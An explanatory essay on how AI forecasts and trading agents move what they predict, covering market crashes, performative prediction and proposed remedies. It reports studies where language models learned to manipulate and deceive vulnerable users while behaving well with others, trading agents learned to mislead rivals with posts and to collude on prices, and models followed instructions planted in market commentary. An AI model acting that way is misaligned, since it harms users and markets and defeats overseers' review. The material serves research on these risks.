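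In January 1988, a presidential task force led by Nicholas Brady estimated that portfolio insurance had covered $60 billion to $90 billion of shares. Between Wednesday 14 October and Friday 16 October 1987, US share prices fell by about 10%. Under their formulas, portfolio insurers should have sold at least $12 billion in response, but they had sold less than $4 billion when the markets closed for the weekend. Other traders could work out that the insurers had more to sell, and some sold ahead of them.

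On Monday 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index fell 22.6%, its largest one-day percentage fall. According to the Brady report, portfolio insurers sold about $2 billion of shares that day and about $4 billion of index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index. Their futures sales made up about 40% of that market's volume, excluding trades by the exchange's floor traders.

Such selling can build on itself. Suppose that every 1% fall in prices makes insurers sell $1.5 billion, and every $1 billion of sales lowers prices by 0.5%. Each 1% fall then causes a further fall of 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75%, which is a feedback gain of 0.75, so bad news that would have lowered prices by 1% lowers them by 1/(1 − 0.75), or 4%. If nervous buyers raise the impact to 0.7% per billion, the gain passes 1 and prices keep falling until new buyers arrive or the insurers finish selling. These figures are invented,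 and nobody knew the real ones in 1987.

### A theory that came true and then failed

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argues in *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006) that option-pricing theory changed the market it described. When an options exchange opened in Chicago in 1973, prices there often differed considerably from those given by the theory's formula. Traders began to carry printed sheets of the formula's values and to buy options that were cheaper than those values, which moved prices towards them. MacKenzie calls this effect, in which using a model makes the world more like the model, Barnesian performativity, after the sociologist Barry Barnes.

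He treats portfolio insurance as a possible case of the opposite, counterperformativity, in which using a theory makes it less accurate. The theory assumed that prices move smoothly, and trading on it may have helped make them jump. Since 1987, index options that pay out in a crash have usually cost more than the original formula implies. Someone who tested the formula in the early 1980s would have found it increasingly accurate, but the test would not have shown what would happen when many funds used it to decide when to sell and all sold at once.

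Economists still dispute how much portfolio insurance contributed to the fall. The insurers' $6 billion of sales on 19 October came to only about 0.2% of the value of all US shares. The economist Richard Roll compared 23 national markets and found that 19 fell by more than 20% that month, although few investors outside the United States used portfolio insurance.

Neither point rules out insurance as a cause of the fall. Other markets may have been following Wall Street, and the effect of sales on prices depends on how many buyers are present that day, not on the total value of all shares. In 1990 Leland and the economist Gérard Gennotte published a model in which modest insurance sales cause a crash because other investors mistake them for sales by people with bad news. Investors in the model have much less reason to panic if they know why the insurers are selling. Insurance probably deepened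 a fall that had already begun, but nobody can measure by how much.

### The losses of August 2007 and the 2010 Flash Crash

Funds can also interfere with one another by holding similar positions. In August 2007, several quantitative hedge funds, which choose shares by computer, suffered large losses within days. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo, who reconstructed the episode, think at least one large fund had to close its positions quickly to raise cash. This moved prices against other funds with similar holdings, which had to cut their positions too because they had borrowed heavily. A simple version of the funds' strategy lost nearly 7% in three days and gained about 6% on the fourth. The quick rebound suggests forced trading, rather than news about the companies, had moved the prices.

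In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by about 9% and recovered within the hour. American regulators traced much of the fall to a program selling about $4.1 billion of index futures. Its selling rate was set to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought the futures and quickly resold them to one another, so volume rose and the program sold faster. Some researchers dispute how much the program contributed. The futures price stopped falling after an automatic rule paused trading for five seconds.

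### Circuit breakers and their side effects

A market-wide circuit breaker stops all trading when prices fall too far. US exchanges adopted the idea after the Brady report recommended it. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again at 13%, except late in the day. At 20%, trading stops for the rest of the day. The pause gives people time to check the news and buyers time to find money. The circuit breaker stopped trading on four days in March 2020.

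Traders can forecast trading halts as well as prices. If they expect a halt, they may sell early to avoid being stuck, and their selling can trigger it. Economists call this the magnet effect. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market at 7%. It closed the market on two of its first four days. Both times, prices fell the remaining two percentage points within minutes after the pause. The regulator then suspended the rule. The case suggests a magnet effect, but the market was already weak and the two limits were unusually close together.

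Pausing trading in one security can disrupt trading in others. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges imposed nearly 1,300 such pauses. Some funds that hold baskets of shares traded far below the value of those shares, partly because traders couldn't price the ones that had stopped trading. The overall effect of circuit breakers is hard to measure because, as with seeded hurricanes, nobody can observe the same event without the intervention.

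### Errors that don't average out

If AI traders made different mistakes, many of those mistakes would cancel out, and a market would seldom need a circuit breaker. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, examined whether they do. They split each trade into two parts:

trade = λ × (fundamental value − price) + r.

The first part is corrective, because it pushes the price towards what the asset is worth. λ measures how strongly a trader responds to a mispricing. If a share is worth $120 and costs $100, a trader with a λ of 1.5 buys 30 shares because of the mispricing. The non-corrective part, r, is everything else, such as a reaction to recent price movements or to the tone of the news. It can be sensible, so it isn't simply an error.

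Let σ² be the variance of one trader's r, a measure of how widely it varies, and let ρ be the average correlation between two traders' r. For N traders,

variance of the average r = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The first term shrinks as traders join the market, but the second stays the same and sets a floor on the variance. In the data that Ross and colleagues collected, σ² was 0.021 and the floor was 0.010. By the formula, 100 independent traders would reduce the variance to 0.0002, but 100 traders with this correlation would reduce it only to 0.0101, about as low as two independent traders would.

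These numbers come from 7 language models that each responded to 64 scenarios, which varied in mispricing, recent trend, volatility and analysts' views. Ross and colleagues averaged five answers per scenario, removed each model's response to the mispricing and correlated what was left between pairs of models. The correlation was higher for pairs of more capable models. The pair's average score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, accounted for 58% of the variation in correlation, and a ranking based on users' preferences accounted for 47%. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference.

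The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so they are far from independent and the link with capability is less certain than the statistics imply. Weaker models may also have been less alike simply because their answers were more random. Averaging five answers removes some of this randomness, so agents making single decisions would probably be less correlated than the panel's averaged answers.

Ross and colleagues also divide r by source. One part comes from the training that models of the same family share, another from circumstances that all traders share, such as reading the same news and running out of cash at the same time, and the rest is specific to each trader. Buying models from several companies can reduce the effect of shared training but not of shared circumstances.

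### When every trader reads the same false report

Correlation isn't always harmful. Ross and colleagues also simulated a market in one asset, whose value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Some traders were copies of one language model, and the rest were "noise traders" who bought and sold at random. The average distance between price and value fell steadily as AI traders replaced noise traders.

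When AI models did all the trading, the model that traded most forcefully kept prices closest to value. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite had a λ of 1.51 and an error of 1.33, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a λ of 1.15 and an error of 2.10. Claude Haiku 4.5 came between them on both measures. Sonnet had the highest capability scores of the three, so general ability did not determine how well a model corrected prices. The traders saw the current price in every round. Equally forceful trading on old prices could overshoot, as it did with the Dutch batteries.

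The researchers then gave every trader the same eight pieces of commentary in each round. Mixed, ordinary commentary did little harm. But when all eight pieces claimed that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high, the AI traders sold shares they should have bought. With only AI traders in the market, tracking error reached five to seven times its level in a market of only noise traders. Sonnet traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% under ordinary commentary.

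This was a severe test. The commentary also told the traders to use the lower value, so the result partly measures how readily models follow instructions in what they read. The markets had no informed traders who had not read the commentary and could profit by buying. Each market had only one AI model, so the results show the danger of a shared source more directly than the danger of similarity between different models. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that real markets have many related assets and traders who adapt, which could make the effect larger or smaller.

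### How many agents it takes to cause a crash

Wang and Saxena looked for the point at which similar decisions cause a crash. They first gave three language models a holding of 300 shares and an unsourced headline claiming that regulators were investigating the company. The DeepSeek and Gemini models sold every time, and an OpenAI model, Luna, sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold the whole holding. Without a headline, the DeepSeek model often sold after a large price fall if it had already lost money, the Gemini model sometimes bought and sometimes sold, and Luna did nothing.

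The models also fell for a real hoax from 2000, a false press release that cut Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. Recognising a famous hoax did not prove that a model had good judgement. When the Gemini model was given a false 2013 report of explosions at the White House that named Barack Obama, it often identified the hoax and sold in 28% of cases. When "the President" replaced his name, it sold in 96% of cases.

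Wang and Saxena then used the choices they had measured to simulate a market in which each agent made a decision every four minutes. After the fake headline, agents based on the DeepSeek model caused a flash crash (a fall of at least 5%) in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 30% with 150, 92% with 200 and every run with 300. Results for the other two models were similar.

So few agents are enough because of how fast they sell. The only steady buyers in the simulation are value traders, who buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100. Selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes means selling 200 a second, so the price should settle about $2.50 below $100. In the simulation, it fell 2.6%. Four hundred agents own the same number of shares but sell them within four minutes, which by the same calculation would lower the price by about $6. The average fall in the simulation was larger,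 at 9.6%, because of large single orders and growing price impact.

The number of agents needed to make a crash nearly certain rose roughly in proportion to the market's depth, up to ten times the original depth. Spreading out the agents' decisions also helped, much as random delays help with car chargers. When each agent had its own cycle of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in 13% of runs, though 600 still did in 97%. Mixing the three models made almost no difference to the crash triggered by the headline, because all three sold in response to it.

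Agents could also deepen a fall that someone else had started. The table gives the average largest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents:

| Market | Fake headline | Gradual sale of 120,000 shares | Crash the size of 2010's |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| AI agents, no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| With the exchange's pause for single shares | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| With limits on each agent's position and losses | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
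| With an automatic freeze on agents' orders | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The exchange's pause did not trigger during the headline crash. It compares the current price with the average over the previous five minutes, and because the agents sold over four minutes, the average fell too. The freeze worked better because it stopped the agents' new orders for ten minutes after a sharp fall within one minute, without using the language model. It occasionally gave false alarms. In a calm hour, it stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times.

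The details of a loss limit matter even more. The limits in the table stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3%. When Wang and Saxena made agents sell at that point instead, the price fell by more than half after 400 of 450 shocks, because each wave of sales pushed more agents past their limits. Like portfolio insurance, that rule protects a single investor whose sales barely move the price, but it fails when everybody uses it.

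The study makes a strong case that rapid, identical selling is dangerous, but its agent counts are not forecasts for a real exchange. Every agent owned the same stock, and most of the runs took decisions from a table of earlier answers instead of asking a model about each trade. A check of 15 runs using Luna live gave the same crash rates. Wang and Saxena note that the brokerage Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts traded by AI agents in September 2026. About 1% of those accounts could crash a market five times as deep as the study's basic one if they all held the same stock and followed one model's decisions.

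### Similar decisions without herding

Some laboratory evidence suggests that AI could make markets calmer. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Hansen and Lee, economists at the US Federal Reserve, repeated classic herding experiments with language models in place of people. Each participant in such experiments has some private information about an asset and can see what others have done, and herds by following the others against that information. The models herded less than people do and relied mainly on their private information. They herded more when Hansen and Lee explicitly guided them to maximise profit, since other participants' trades can contain useful information.

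This is consistent with the other two studies, because the Federal Reserve experiments gave participants separate private information, while the false commentary and the fake headline gave many agents the same input. Traders who don't copy one another will still sell together if they read the same headline and interpret it the same way, so a market could have less herding and still have more crashes.

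*Fin-Bias* (2026) helps to distinguish copying from reaching similar judgments. It had language models rate investments from reports by human analysts, with and without the analysts' own ratings. Without the ratings, proprietary models such as GPT-5 and Claude had average agreement scores with the analysts from the mid-80s to the low 90s. Including the ratings raised the scores of nearly all the models, many to averages above 90%. So the models did copy the ratings to some extent, but most of their agreement with the analysts did not depend on seeing them.

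Experiments on bubbles, in which prices rise far above what an asset is worth, give mixed results. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), markets of language models usually priced assets near their fundamental value and had weaker bubbles than human markets. But the models' final wealth varied less than people's, which suggests that they used similar strategies.

Ouyang and Sui (2026) used fourteen models in *Dissecting AI Trading* and found more human-like behaviour. Their agents expected recent price rises to continue, and during a bubble they wrote of plans to ride it. Instructions discouraging these habits made bubbles smaller, while instructions encouraging them made bubbles larger. A firm's instructions to its agents can therefore matter as well as its choice of model. All of these findings come from simulations or laboratory tasks, and none of them measures AI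 agents' effects on a real market.

### The Bank of England's position

The Bank of England has publicly moved from monitoring AI traders to considering how to stop them. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, told MPs that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, as the journalist Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. Hall named herding as a possible future risk.

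In a June 2026 speech, *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. She warned that agents could amplify volatility in a crisis if they responded alike to the same triggers. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, on simulations to find out which design choices make agents herd.

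Breeden suggested that this work could also explore giving agents goals that take public policy into account, and market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches for faulty AI models. She thought having a person oversee every action an agent takes was unlikely to be realistic.

Hall returned to the subject on 11 November 2026 in a speech titled *Principals and Agents* (Bank of England, 2026). According to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026), he warned that autonomous agents could amplify volatility and threaten liquidity, the ease of trading without moving the price much. He also warned that they might collude, which would be a different problem from accidentally acting alike.

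In its November assessment, the Financial Policy Committee again judged that the use of AI agents in the most important financial functions was limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The committee wanted safeguards to grow along with agents' authority. It pointed out that agents could move deposits and investments faster than institutions and regulators could respond, even if each agent did what its owner intended.

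In a survey that the Bank and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority published in October, 80% of the firms that answered the full survey used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The survey covers financial services in general, so these agents may be handling customer queries or paperwork instead of trades.

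If AI agents take over more trading, supervisors may struggle to establish why many agents sold at once. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* that exchange records show what an agent ordered but not why, that the agent's own explanation can be wrong, and that rerunning it on the same inputs may produce a different decision. An operator could trigger a market-wide kill switch without knowing the reason for the selling, but would have to decide within minutes. The switch would also stop any agents that were buying, and traders who saw it coming would have the same incentive to sell early as with any other halt.

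## Systems that gain by moving what they predict

The agents in Wang and Saxena's simulated market caused crashes without aiming to, and the battery owners did not intend to make the Dutch grid swing either. A system's influence over what it predicts is more dangerous when using it increases the system's reward, because training then strengthens whatever behaviour moves the outcome. This can happen even if the developer rewards only accuracy.

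### A correct forecast that causes a bank run

People judge probability forecasts with a scoring rule, a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The Brier loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance of the event is q, a forecast of p has an expected loss of

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

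For a fixed q, this is lowest when p = q, so a forecaster does best by reporting what it believes. A rule with this property is called proper. But q must be fixed, a condition the computer scientist John McCarthy stated in 1956, as quoted in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025): "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event".

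Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast of whether a bank will suffer a run. If the forecast is below 50%, depositors stay calm and the chance of a run is 10%. If it is higher, many of them withdraw their money and the chance is 95%. Two forecasts are then self-consistent, 10% and 95%. At either of them p equals q, so the expected loss is p(1 − p):

- forecasting 10%: 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09
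- forecasting 95%: 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475

A forecaster judged only on accuracy therefore cuts its prediction loss almost in half by announcing the run, because a nearly certain run is easier to predict than the fate of a bank that will probably survive. The announcement becomes true once the newspaper prints it, so an honesty check would find nothing wrong.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) use a similar example in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, with self-consistent forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90%. The Brier loss is the same at 10% and 90%, so if the top value were even slightly higher, the rule would favour the run. They show that for any yes-or-no event, a strictly proper rule favours either the lowest or the highest self-consistent forecast. Which one depends on the formula and the numbers.

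### How wrong the best-scoring forecast can be

The best-scoring forecast may be incorrect, as with the lopsided coin described earlier. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations with exactly one correct forecast in which a different forecast scores better. They also show that when the outcome's response to the forecast is smooth and otherwise arbitrary, the best-scoring forecast is almost never correct unless it lies at the edge of the possible range.

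Exaggeration pays because a small error costs very little. The penalty for an error is its square, while the benefit of making the outcome more predictable grows in direct proportion to the exaggeration. For the Brier loss and a yes-or-no event, the bound that Oesterheld and colleagues derive comes to

error ≤ feedback gain × distance of the forecast from 50%.

The coin has a gain of 0.2, and its best-scoring forecast, 83%, is 33 points from 50%. The error can be at most a fifth of that distance, or 6.7 points, and it equals that limit. Stronger feedback allows much larger errors. Suppose the chance of an event is 40% plus 0.4 times the forecast. The correct forecast is 67%, with a loss of 0.222. The best-scoring forecast is 100%, which lowers the loss to 0.200 even though it raises the chance of the event only to 80%.

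Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random worlds with five possible outcomes and a linear response to the forecast. The distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10 and exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of the worlds. Because these are toy worlds, the results show that large errors can occur without a highly contrived setup, but they don't measure how common such errors are in practice.

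A better scoring rule only partly helps. For yes-or-no events with limited feedback, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that make the error arbitrarily small, but the penalty for a given error then varies enormously with the forecast. An expert might face a penalty of millions of dollars for a small error near 67% and of a few cents for the same error near 50%. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can remove the error. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to a model of yes-or-no forecasts and constructs a simple class of rules that discourage manipulation.

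All of this describes what the best-scoring forecast would be. It doesn't follow that training will find it.

### Which training methods reveal the incentive

Oesterheld and colleagues show that several training methods, like the repeated retraining described earlier, lead to self-consistent forecasts when they converge, because the methods take outcomes as given. A model trained this way could still end up forecasting the bank run at 95%, but because it started above 50%, not because that forecast has a lower loss.

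*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested when this protection fails. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. A news recommender, for example, can raise its accuracy by predicting clicks better or by driving away the readers whose clicks are hard to predict. The second incentive may exist without affecting the recommender's behavior. The paper calls an incentive hidden if the learner would not act on it even after unlimited training, and revealed if it would.

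In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so zero is the best forecast for each. But if it forecasts more than 0.5 for one, the other becomes perfectly predictable in the next round. In the second test, a learner can give up half a point now to gain a full point in the next round, although its training objective counts only the current round. A learner passes each test by ignoring the future benefit.

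Ordinary gradient-based training passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the learners often failed, even though the objective had not changed. A learner that had made its own future easier tended to have a better score when learners were selected for copying.

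Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, failed the second test in three of five runs without any copying, so selection between learners was not the only cause. Because the learner seldom changed its action, most of its data on giving up the half point came from rounds when it was also collecting the benefit of having given it up the round before. This made the sacrifice look more profitable than it was.

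In a simulated news service, population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, but it also made readers' interests drift faster and further. The extra drift appeared only when the recommender's accuracy was above 60%. Below that, population-based training shifted readers' interests less than ordinary training did. A developer who tested an early, inaccurate version could therefore miss the problem.

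Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again by rotating the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that each learner's influence benefited the next one to arrive. This nearly eliminated the failures in the two simple tests, except in some settings with small populations, but it did not work in the news service. It would also be hard to apply to a banking system, which has no copies to rotate learners through.

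Selection can also happen outside the laboratory. When a firm keeps its most profitable trading agents and retires the rest, the process resembles population-based training, however each agent learned. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists economic competition among the pressures that could produce forecasters that exploit their influence. It also lists the possibility that a model trained only on historical data generalises badly once its forecasts begin to affect outcomes. The argument is theoretical in both cases.

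### Language models that learned to manipulate users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) describes language models trained with reinforcement learning to win approval from simulated users, much as a company might train on thumbs-up ratings. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify those users and behaved appropriately with everyone else.

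This makes the behaviour hard to find by sampling. A reviewer who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has about a one-in-three chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

The experiment is evidence that language models can learn to influence the source of their reward. It is weaker evidence about forecasting, because the reward was approval. A model trained for accuracy would have to influence its reward less directly, by making forecasts that change what people do and so change the outcome in a way that improves its score.

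### Traders that profit by moving prices

Traders have a more direct incentive to influence prices, because someone who owns a share gains when its price rises, whether or not the rise was predictable.

*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) describes how a trader might profit solely from how prices respond to trades. In an invented example, buying 100 shares one at a time raises the price by a cent each time, but selling all 100 in a single order lowers it by only 10 cents. The trader pays about 50 cents above the starting price on average and sells at least 90 cents above it, making a profit of at least $40 without any information about the company. Real opportunities are rarely this obvious, but a trader using reinforcement learning can search for subtler ones by trial and error.

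In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) gave a learning trader a way to move prices through social media posts as well as through its own orders. The trader worked in a simulated exchange that replayed real orders for nine securities. About every 30 seconds, it produced one number for how many shares to buy or sell and another for the tone of a post, from extremely negative to extremely positive. A language model then wrote the post. A second trader read a sample of posts about once a minute and traded on the assumption that prices would follow the tone of the posts.

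The learning trader's only reward was the change in its portfolio's value, and its inputs included no information about what the second number did. With posting switched on, its average daily profit rose by 50%, from about $533 to $803, and profit rose for seven of the nine securities. Byrd concludes that the learning trader learned to mislead the other trader.

The experiment makes it plausible that a profit-seeking learner would find this kind of manipulation, but 50% is not a reliable estimate of how much it would earn. The second trader's average daily loss grew by only about $2.50, so nearly all of the extra $270 must have come from elsewhere, presumably from the replayed orders, which could not react to a manipulated price. Profits also varied by well over $1,000 between runs for most of the securities, so chance could explain part of the gain. Byrd measured the gain on the same hour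 of trading that the learner had trained on, and the second trader never learned to discount the posts.

Byrd also recalls an earlier simulation in which a learning trader discovered spoofing. Spoofing is placing orders with the intent to cancel them, to give a false impression of supply or demand. Because the definition depends on intent, it is unclear how a regulator should apply it to a network that has no concept of an order.

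Real traders can be as predictable as Byrd's second trader. Positive-feedback investors buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, as portfolio insurers did in 1987. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) reports research by the economists Winston Wei Dou and Itay Goldstein on how informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate these investors. In a hypothetical example, speculators buy a $100 share until its price reaches $104, positive-feedback investors respond by buying and push the price to $110, and the speculators sell to them. The strategy depends on planning, because an agent that considers only the next step would see the first purchases as a mistake. It may also depend on coordination, since one speculator may be too small to start a trend.

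Some language models have coordinated without being trained or told to do so. In experiments that Ren and colleagues review, GPT-4 agents that set prices for competing firms quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of their instructions raised or lowered those prices. Reading the agents' reasoning is not a dependable safeguard, because in another study in the same review, the model whose stated reasoning was most faithful still kept prices above the competitive level.

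### Performative power

How much a system can gain by steering depends on how much it can move. In 2022 Moritz Hardt, Meena Jagadeesan and Celestine Mendler-Dünner proposed a measure of this, performative power, which Fybish and Susnjak list among the ideas related to performative prediction. In words, it is the largest average change in people's behaviour that the operator could cause by switching from its current system to any other it could deploy:

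power = max over available systems f of the average of distance(z, z_f).

Here z is what a person does under the current system, and z_f is what the same person would do under f.

Suppose 2% of depositors withdraw their money when the newspaper forecasts a 10% chance of a run, and another 38% would withdraw if it forecast 95%. If the change from not withdrawing to withdrawing counts as a distance of 1, the newspaper's power over withdrawals is at least 0.38. A weather service has no power over the rain, so it cannot improve its rainfall scores by steering the rain toward its forecasts.

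The measure depends on what the operator can do. Byrd's trader gained power when it became able to post, although its objective stayed the same. Competition can reduce power. Oesterheld and colleagues show that in a prediction market where each trader has little weight, the market's forecast is close to a self-consistent one, because no single trader gains much by distorting it. But that reasoning assumes that traders act separately, and coordinating speculators would not.

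Because power is an average, it can also be low when harm is concentrated in a few users. A chatbot that completely controlled the behaviour of 2% of its users and had no effect on the others would have a power of only 0.02.

### Forecasts that nobody reads

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed removing the incentive with a counterfactual oracle, a question-answering system that earns a score only when nobody sees its answer. A random draw decides whether to hide each answer. If the answer is hidden, an automatic process waits for the outcome and scores the forecast. Because a scored forecast can't affect the outcome, the best-scoring answer is an honest forecast of what will happen if nobody reads it.

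The main objection is that the newspaper's readers want to know how likely a run is now that the forecast is public, while the oracle estimates how likely it would be if the forecast had stayed hidden. In an epidemic, it would forecast the infections that would occur without its warning, which is useful for deciding whether to act but not for planning hospital beds after people have responded. If the draw hides one answer in a hundred, the system also learns from only 1% of its forecasts, and the hidden one may be the warning that people needed.

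The guarantee covers only the score. If developers keep only the oracles whose published answers seem most useful, they bring back the kind of selection that revealed the incentive in Krueger and colleagues' tests.

### Forecasters that compete

Another approach is to ask for a separate forecast for each action a decision-maker might take. Once someone has chosen an action, the forecast no longer affects the outcome, but the forecaster can still influence the choice. Suppose plan A would succeed 50% of the time and plan B 25%. An honest forecaster leads the manager to choose A and has an expected Brier loss of 0.25. A forecaster that reports 20% for A and 25% for B leads the manager to choose B, and its expected loss falls to 0.19. The manager never tries A, so the false forecast goes undiscovered. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*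 also finds that ordinary proper scoring rules generally fail even for conditional forecasts.

Hudson's remedy is to use at least two forecasters and reward each one only for beating the other. Steering the manager towards a predictable plan then improves both scores equally, so neither forecaster gains. Suppose the manager goes by the more favourable forecast for each plan. If one forecaster says 20% for plan A and the other honestly says 50%, the manager chooses A. The liar's expected loss is 0.34, against 0.25 for the honest forecaster, so the liar loses the contest by 0.09. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the manager chooses the best plan and receives honest forecasts for it. Among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only such zero-sum rules achieve this.

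Hudson also trained small neural networks to forecast the results of eight possible actions. Networks trained without competition became more accurate about the chosen action and less accurate about the rest, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. Networks trained to compete avoided this. Competition also removed manipulation that a network had already learned, faster than taking away the opportunity to manipulate did.

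The proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. The method still worked when Hudson's experiments relaxed this assumption slightly, but real forecasters may share a mistake, as related language models do when they trade. The method doesn't penalize a shared mistake, because the two scores cancel out. It also suits advice to one decision-maker better than public forecasts. A public forecast of what will happen if the central bank lends to the troubled bank can still frighten thousands of depositors, and the central bank doesn't choose how they react.

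### A forecaster without goals

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues proposed a more radical change, a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals of its own and would not choose actions to bring anything about. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use them to estimate the probability that a statement is true, allowing for uncertainty about which theory is right. People could use the system for research or to block another AI system's action if the estimated chance of harm is too high.

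Such a system would not predict a bank run to improve its score, because it would not choose answers for their effects. But if forecasts of 10% and 95% would each be correct once published, the evidence about the bank does not determine which one to give. Some detail of the system's design or training would then determine the forecast, and through it whether the run happens.

Training may also fail to produce a system without goals. The proposal is a research plan, and Krueger and colleagues found that changing the training method can alter which incentives a learner acts on, even when its stated objective stays the same. Finally, someone could connect a Scientist AI to software that carries out whichever action the AI rates most likely to succeed, and the combined system would be an agent even if the Scientist AI alone was not.

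## What changes when an AI agent holds control authority

In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a forecasting system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres, and staff decided whether to apply them. By 2018 the system was applying the settings itself.

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an AI system that controlled cooling in data centres. Every five minutes, the system read thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect temperature and energy use, and the system chose the combination that used the least energy within a set of safety limits. It discarded any option in which it had low confidence. A local controller then checked the choice against its own limits before applying it. Operators could take over at any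 time, which returned the building to its ordinary automatic rules.

This is the third level of control authority, action within limits people set. Greece's Eva had at most the same level. Google's system used 12% less energy per unit of cooling at launch than in the past, and about 30% less nine months later. A comparison with the past can't separate the system's effect from the effects of other changes to the buildings.

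Later trials used a better comparison. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports live experiments by DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane, which tested a learning agent against the existing controls at two sites. The agent used about 13% less energy in a commercial building and 9% less on a university campus. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that these were two field trials, not a broad rollout. The agent set targets for the existing controllers rather than replacing them, and handed control back when it had no safe action.

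### Controlling plasma

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from its atoms. Controlling a tokamak is a much harder test than controlling a cooling system because the plasma is unstable. In the simulated tokamak in *Praxist* (2026), uncontrolled plasma drifts up or down, and the drift grows as fast as it does in experiments on MAST Upgrade, a British tokamak.

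In 2022 DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported in *Nature* that a neural network had controlled the plasma in a Swiss tokamak, adjusting 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. They had trained the network entirely in a simulator. In the tokamak, it held the plasma in several shapes and kept two separate plasmas going at once.

Other groups have since taken up the approach. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) cites work on tokamaks in the United States, China and South Korea. *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control* (2026) comes from a group that deployed its work on DIII-D, an American machine. On MAST Upgrade, researchers used neural networks for the narrower task of calculating which combinations of coils would change the plasma's shape in a particular way, according to *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma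 shape control via neural network emulators* (2026). DeepMind is also working with Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which wants to use DeepMind's software to simulate a new reactor called SPARC and to test whether AI can help run it, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind partners with fusion startup* (2025). All of this is still research, and no tokamak supplies electricity to a grid.

Cooling systems and tokamaks share several features that make them easier to control. Their sensors report quickly compared with how fast the system changes, and engineers have a good simulator or plenty of past data. A single controller runs each system, and neither air nor plasma reacts to forecasts. Researchers can also tolerate failures during development, since an experimental plasma lasts only seconds and they can soon make another.

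### Utilities mostly want advice

A power grid has many controllers, and some of them respond to forecasts. Utilities have so far given AI a more modest role there. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, Wilden (October 2026) reported that they were using it to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first. Uneven results and a lack of auditable records were holding back wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities couldn't work out afterwards what information an AI system had used, what it had done or why.

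Missing records matter more when an AI system acts than when it only forecasts. Investigators can check a demand forecast against the demand that followed. To judge an action, they need to know what information the system had at the time and which alternatives were available, because the outcome alone doesn't show either.

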